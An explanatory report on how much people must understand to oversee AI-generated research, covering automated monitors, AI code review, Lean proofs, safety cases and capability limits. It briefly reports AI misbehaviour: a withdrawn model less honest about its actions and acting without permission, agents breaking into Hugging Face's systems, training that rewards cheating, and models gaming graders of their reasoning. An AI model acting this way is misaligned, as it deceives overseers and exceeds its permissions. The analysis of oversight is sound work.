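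These figures are rough. Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of this evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

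A supervisor may have to find a fault in a kernel, judge whether a training rule will work on a larger model, or decide whether to start the next training run. Some of these jobs need much less understanding than others.

### Five tasks and the least understanding each needs

| Task | Least understanding that serves it | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a defect | a specification and a check, with no explanation | one list with a tie exposes a sorting routine that fails on ties |
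| Predicting behaviour outside the tested conditions | the reason it works, with its preconditions | AlphaDev's swap move works only if an earlier step has put two items in order |
| Reusing or combining a result | the preconditions, and also the reason if the result has to change | exact division by a magic constant needs a remainder of zero |
| Attributing a gain | a comparison that changes one thing at a time | LLVM's four-item sorting routine gained as much as the others without a swap move |
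| Deciding whether research should go on | a bad test result to stop, or an argument about untested situations to continue | understanding Lion's update rule doesn't tell anyone whether the trained network is safe |

A person can reject a program because of one wrong output, without knowing how the program works. An explanation can even make a defect easier to miss. The published explanation of the 68020 sign function leaves out the input −2^31, so a reader who trusted it would have accepted a faulty variant that a day of exhaustive testing would have caught. Reading the code matters most when nobody has written a full specification, as with the scheduling rule that divides by zero when a job requests no memory.

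Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and estimated that a Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before release. Engineers had missed those bugs, but Claude would still have missed the other two thirds.

**Predicting behaviour outside the tested conditions.** In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0% is what the weak supervisor achieves alone and 100% is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

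The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production. Nobody could have predicted this from the score, but someone who knew why the method worked on the smaller models could at least have asked whether the same reason applied to the larger ones.

LLVM's programmers need to know only the precondition of AlphaDev's swap function to call it. But Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp had to understand the reason for that precondition to extend the saving to longer lists. Methods' separate benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how well they work together. For example, the optimizer that alternates Lion with Muon did worse when Lion also replaced AdamW on the remaining weights.

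A careful comparison can show where a gain came from even if nobody can explain it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI tools, and used developers whose AI use did not change in the same months to estimate how much output would have risen anyway. Their main estimate was an average gain of about 42%, but a stricter choice of comparison group gave about 14%. The researchers are therefore more confident that there was a gain than about its size.

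Surveys give weaker evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, examined another staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a February report on the risks of automated research. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

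Deciding to stop research can require very little understanding. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. She said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people would want. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission.

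OpenAI could hold the model back without knowing why it failed tests. But it hopes to continue training from the same base model, and a list of failed tests is not enough to decide whether to do that. A new version could pass them all and still behave badly in a situation they don't cover.

### Readable code

One view is that people will keep control as long as AI systems deliver code that people can read. Anthropic's definition of good code, which requires that another engineer can understand it, comes close to this view, though Anthropic doesn't claim that readable code is all an overseer needs. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, but they don't all agree. The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve developers also present readable code as an advantage.

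Readable code helps only if somebody reads it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it goes into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI tools had written about 90% of the changes. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The company closed the gap mostly with automated review:

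| Share of changes with | Early on | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were later about 310. On these figures, the number of changes that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, but the number without any human comment quadrupled, from 61 to about 245.

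The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes as a result. This may mean that many of the lost reviews had not been necessary. He and colleagues are cautious about this, because a count of undone changes misses many defects and doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain or whether anyone understands it. They say it is an open question how much a person must understand before code ships.

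The evidence on understanding is thin and mixed. He and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated code weakened developers' understanding, and a controlled experiment in which developers who later worked on code written with AI were at no disadvantage. In Anthropic's own account, an employee described days when everything works and others when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

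People see only a small share of what AI agents do inside Anthropic. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before it runs. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Another system goes through the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person.

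AI reviewers can read everything, but a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person because two AI reviewers are more likely to make the same criticism. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for two people. The study covered papers, so the numbers may differ for code.

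Code that is easy to read can also make a reviewer less careful. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, describes this problem for scientific papers. Reviewers used to take clear prose as a sign of careful work, because writing well took effort. Now that AI systems produce competent prose on demand, it no longer distinguishes good work from bad, and Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore it. Code reviewers can't ignore the code, because it is the work itself rather than a description of it. But tidy names and helpful comments are no longer useful signs of care either. Someone could also deliberately write harmful code that looks harmless, and a reviewer who relies on appearance would approve it.

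When an AI system designs another AI system, even people who read the training code carefully learn only how the network is trained, not what it will do.

### Machine-checked proof

Computer-checked proofs are attractive when results arrive faster than people can review them, because they don't need a careful reader. Mathematics is the furthest along in using them. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* that it was hard to establish that research-level proofs were correct without expert review. By August it was publishing *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which contained model-generated arguments. OpenAI staff had helped to write the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

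On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing on average at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Expert review of a major result usually takes months or years.

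The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Lean is good at catching such mistakes, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at the time.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean would accept no proof that x AND (x−1) is 0 exactly when x is a power of two, because the claim fails for x = 0. But if the person writing the statement defines a power of two as a number with at most one 1-bit, then 0 counts as a power of two, the claim becomes true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

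A checked proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI published estimates of the computing but neither the prompts nor the model's name. It also plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results, so it doesn't treat proof as a substitute for understanding.

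In AI development, proof works best on small parts, such as compiler rewrites and routines for whole numbers. For a kernel that rounds its results, someone has to decide how much error to allow before trying to prove it correct.

For a whole model, the difficulty is specifying what it should do. "The model never gives harmful advice" covers every possible prompt, and nobody has an exact definition of harmful advice. The training loss has an exact definition, but the comparison of Lion with AdamW showed that a network with a lower loss can be less accurate. The theorem about Lion doesn't show that a network is good either, because it also holds for useless networks.

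Proof may be more useful for the software around a model. There is an exact answer to whether every action an agent takes passes through a monitor before it runs, and researchers have already proved properties of an operating system's machine code. Such a proof would not show that the monitor recognizes harmful actions.

### An explanation before work continues

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain, in a safety case, why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

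OpenAI adopted a version of this in September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

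The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the September guidelines:

- check the training data, by hand as well as with AI agents, so that training doesn't reward cheating
- track whether models notice that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run
- keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter afterwards
- monitor training live, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically if an agent misbehaves.

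These measures would help explain why the surrounding controls should prevent or catch bad behaviour, without anyone having to explain why the model behaves as it does. The requirement can therefore be met now, but the argument is only as good as the controls. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

Explaining how a result works is slower. The cases in earlier sections took very different amounts of time:

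| Result | Found | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| best constant for the game's inverse square root | 2003 | 2016 |
| FunSearch's packing rules | 2023 | 2025, by a simpler rule |
| Lion's limit on the weights | early 2023 | October 2023 |
| AlphaDev's rotation by 53 | by January 2023 | no published explanation |

The work may be short, as Herrmann and Pallez's packing experiments were, but it takes people who know the subject, and there are few of them compared with the number of results. One mathematician spending a week on each of OpenAI's 372 families would need about seven years.

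Explanations can also be wrong. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. Besides the weak survey, METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI substantially speeds up research before fully automating it. These faults came to light because outsiders examined the argument. OpenAI has since agreed to let four organisations, including METR, work with its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see source code and training data and talk to the researchers responsible, though such talks are less useful if the researchers can't explain the result either.

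An AI system can supply its own explanation, but if training scores its written reasoning, it may learn to write reasoning that scores well regardless of what it is actually doing. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that monitors can still rely on it.

A good test of an explanation is whether it correctly predicts something that nobody used in making it. The published account of the sign function falls short on this test, while Herrmann and Pallez's reasoning about packing correctly predicts a case in which c12 wastes space. Such a prediction takes seconds to check, far less time than it took to find the explanation. An overseer who can't judge an AI system's explanation directly can still ask for predictions like this and check them.

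### A slightly worse solution that people can explain

If explanations are slow, people could decline to use results they can't explain and accept a small loss. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed something similar for whole AI systems. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want common standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The limits could change as safety techniques earn more trust and human abilities develop.

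For individual programs, choosing an understandable version sometimes sacrifices no performance, as with Herrmann and Pallez's packing rule and Google's readable scheduling rule. In Ullrich and Hack's sorting tests, the loss was small. The handwritten C++ routine took 14% longer than the fastest of the 5,602 programs when timed alone, and only 2.5% longer as part of quicksort.

Small losses matter more when each result builds on the one before. A program with 28 separate kernels, each 2.5% slower than it could be, is 2.5% slower overall. But if a team makes 28 successive improvements to the same system and accepts a 2.5% slowdown each time, the system ends up taking twice as long as it could have. Losses would compound in this way for AI systems that design their successors, so a company that insisted on explanations at every step could fall behind one that did not.

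OpenAI uses this to argue for common standards, which would let companies take more precautions without a competitive disadvantage. It says that pausing the training of its most capable models put it at such a disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

Whether code that nobody fully understands is worth using also depends on how easily people can undo a mistake. Abseil's developers could remove AlphaDev's hash function later. A training method that nobody fully understands is harder to defend, because it shapes a model's behaviour and its effects may appear only after other systems depend on that model.

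Any limit on whole systems needs a way to measure them. OpenAI favours perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better.

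Perplexity has an exact definition, but it measures only part of what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories can't easily compare their figures. A limit based on perplexity could therefore treat two models alike even if their abilities differ widely. OpenAI proposes to base the first limit mainly on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. Outsiders can't check the perplexity figures OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.
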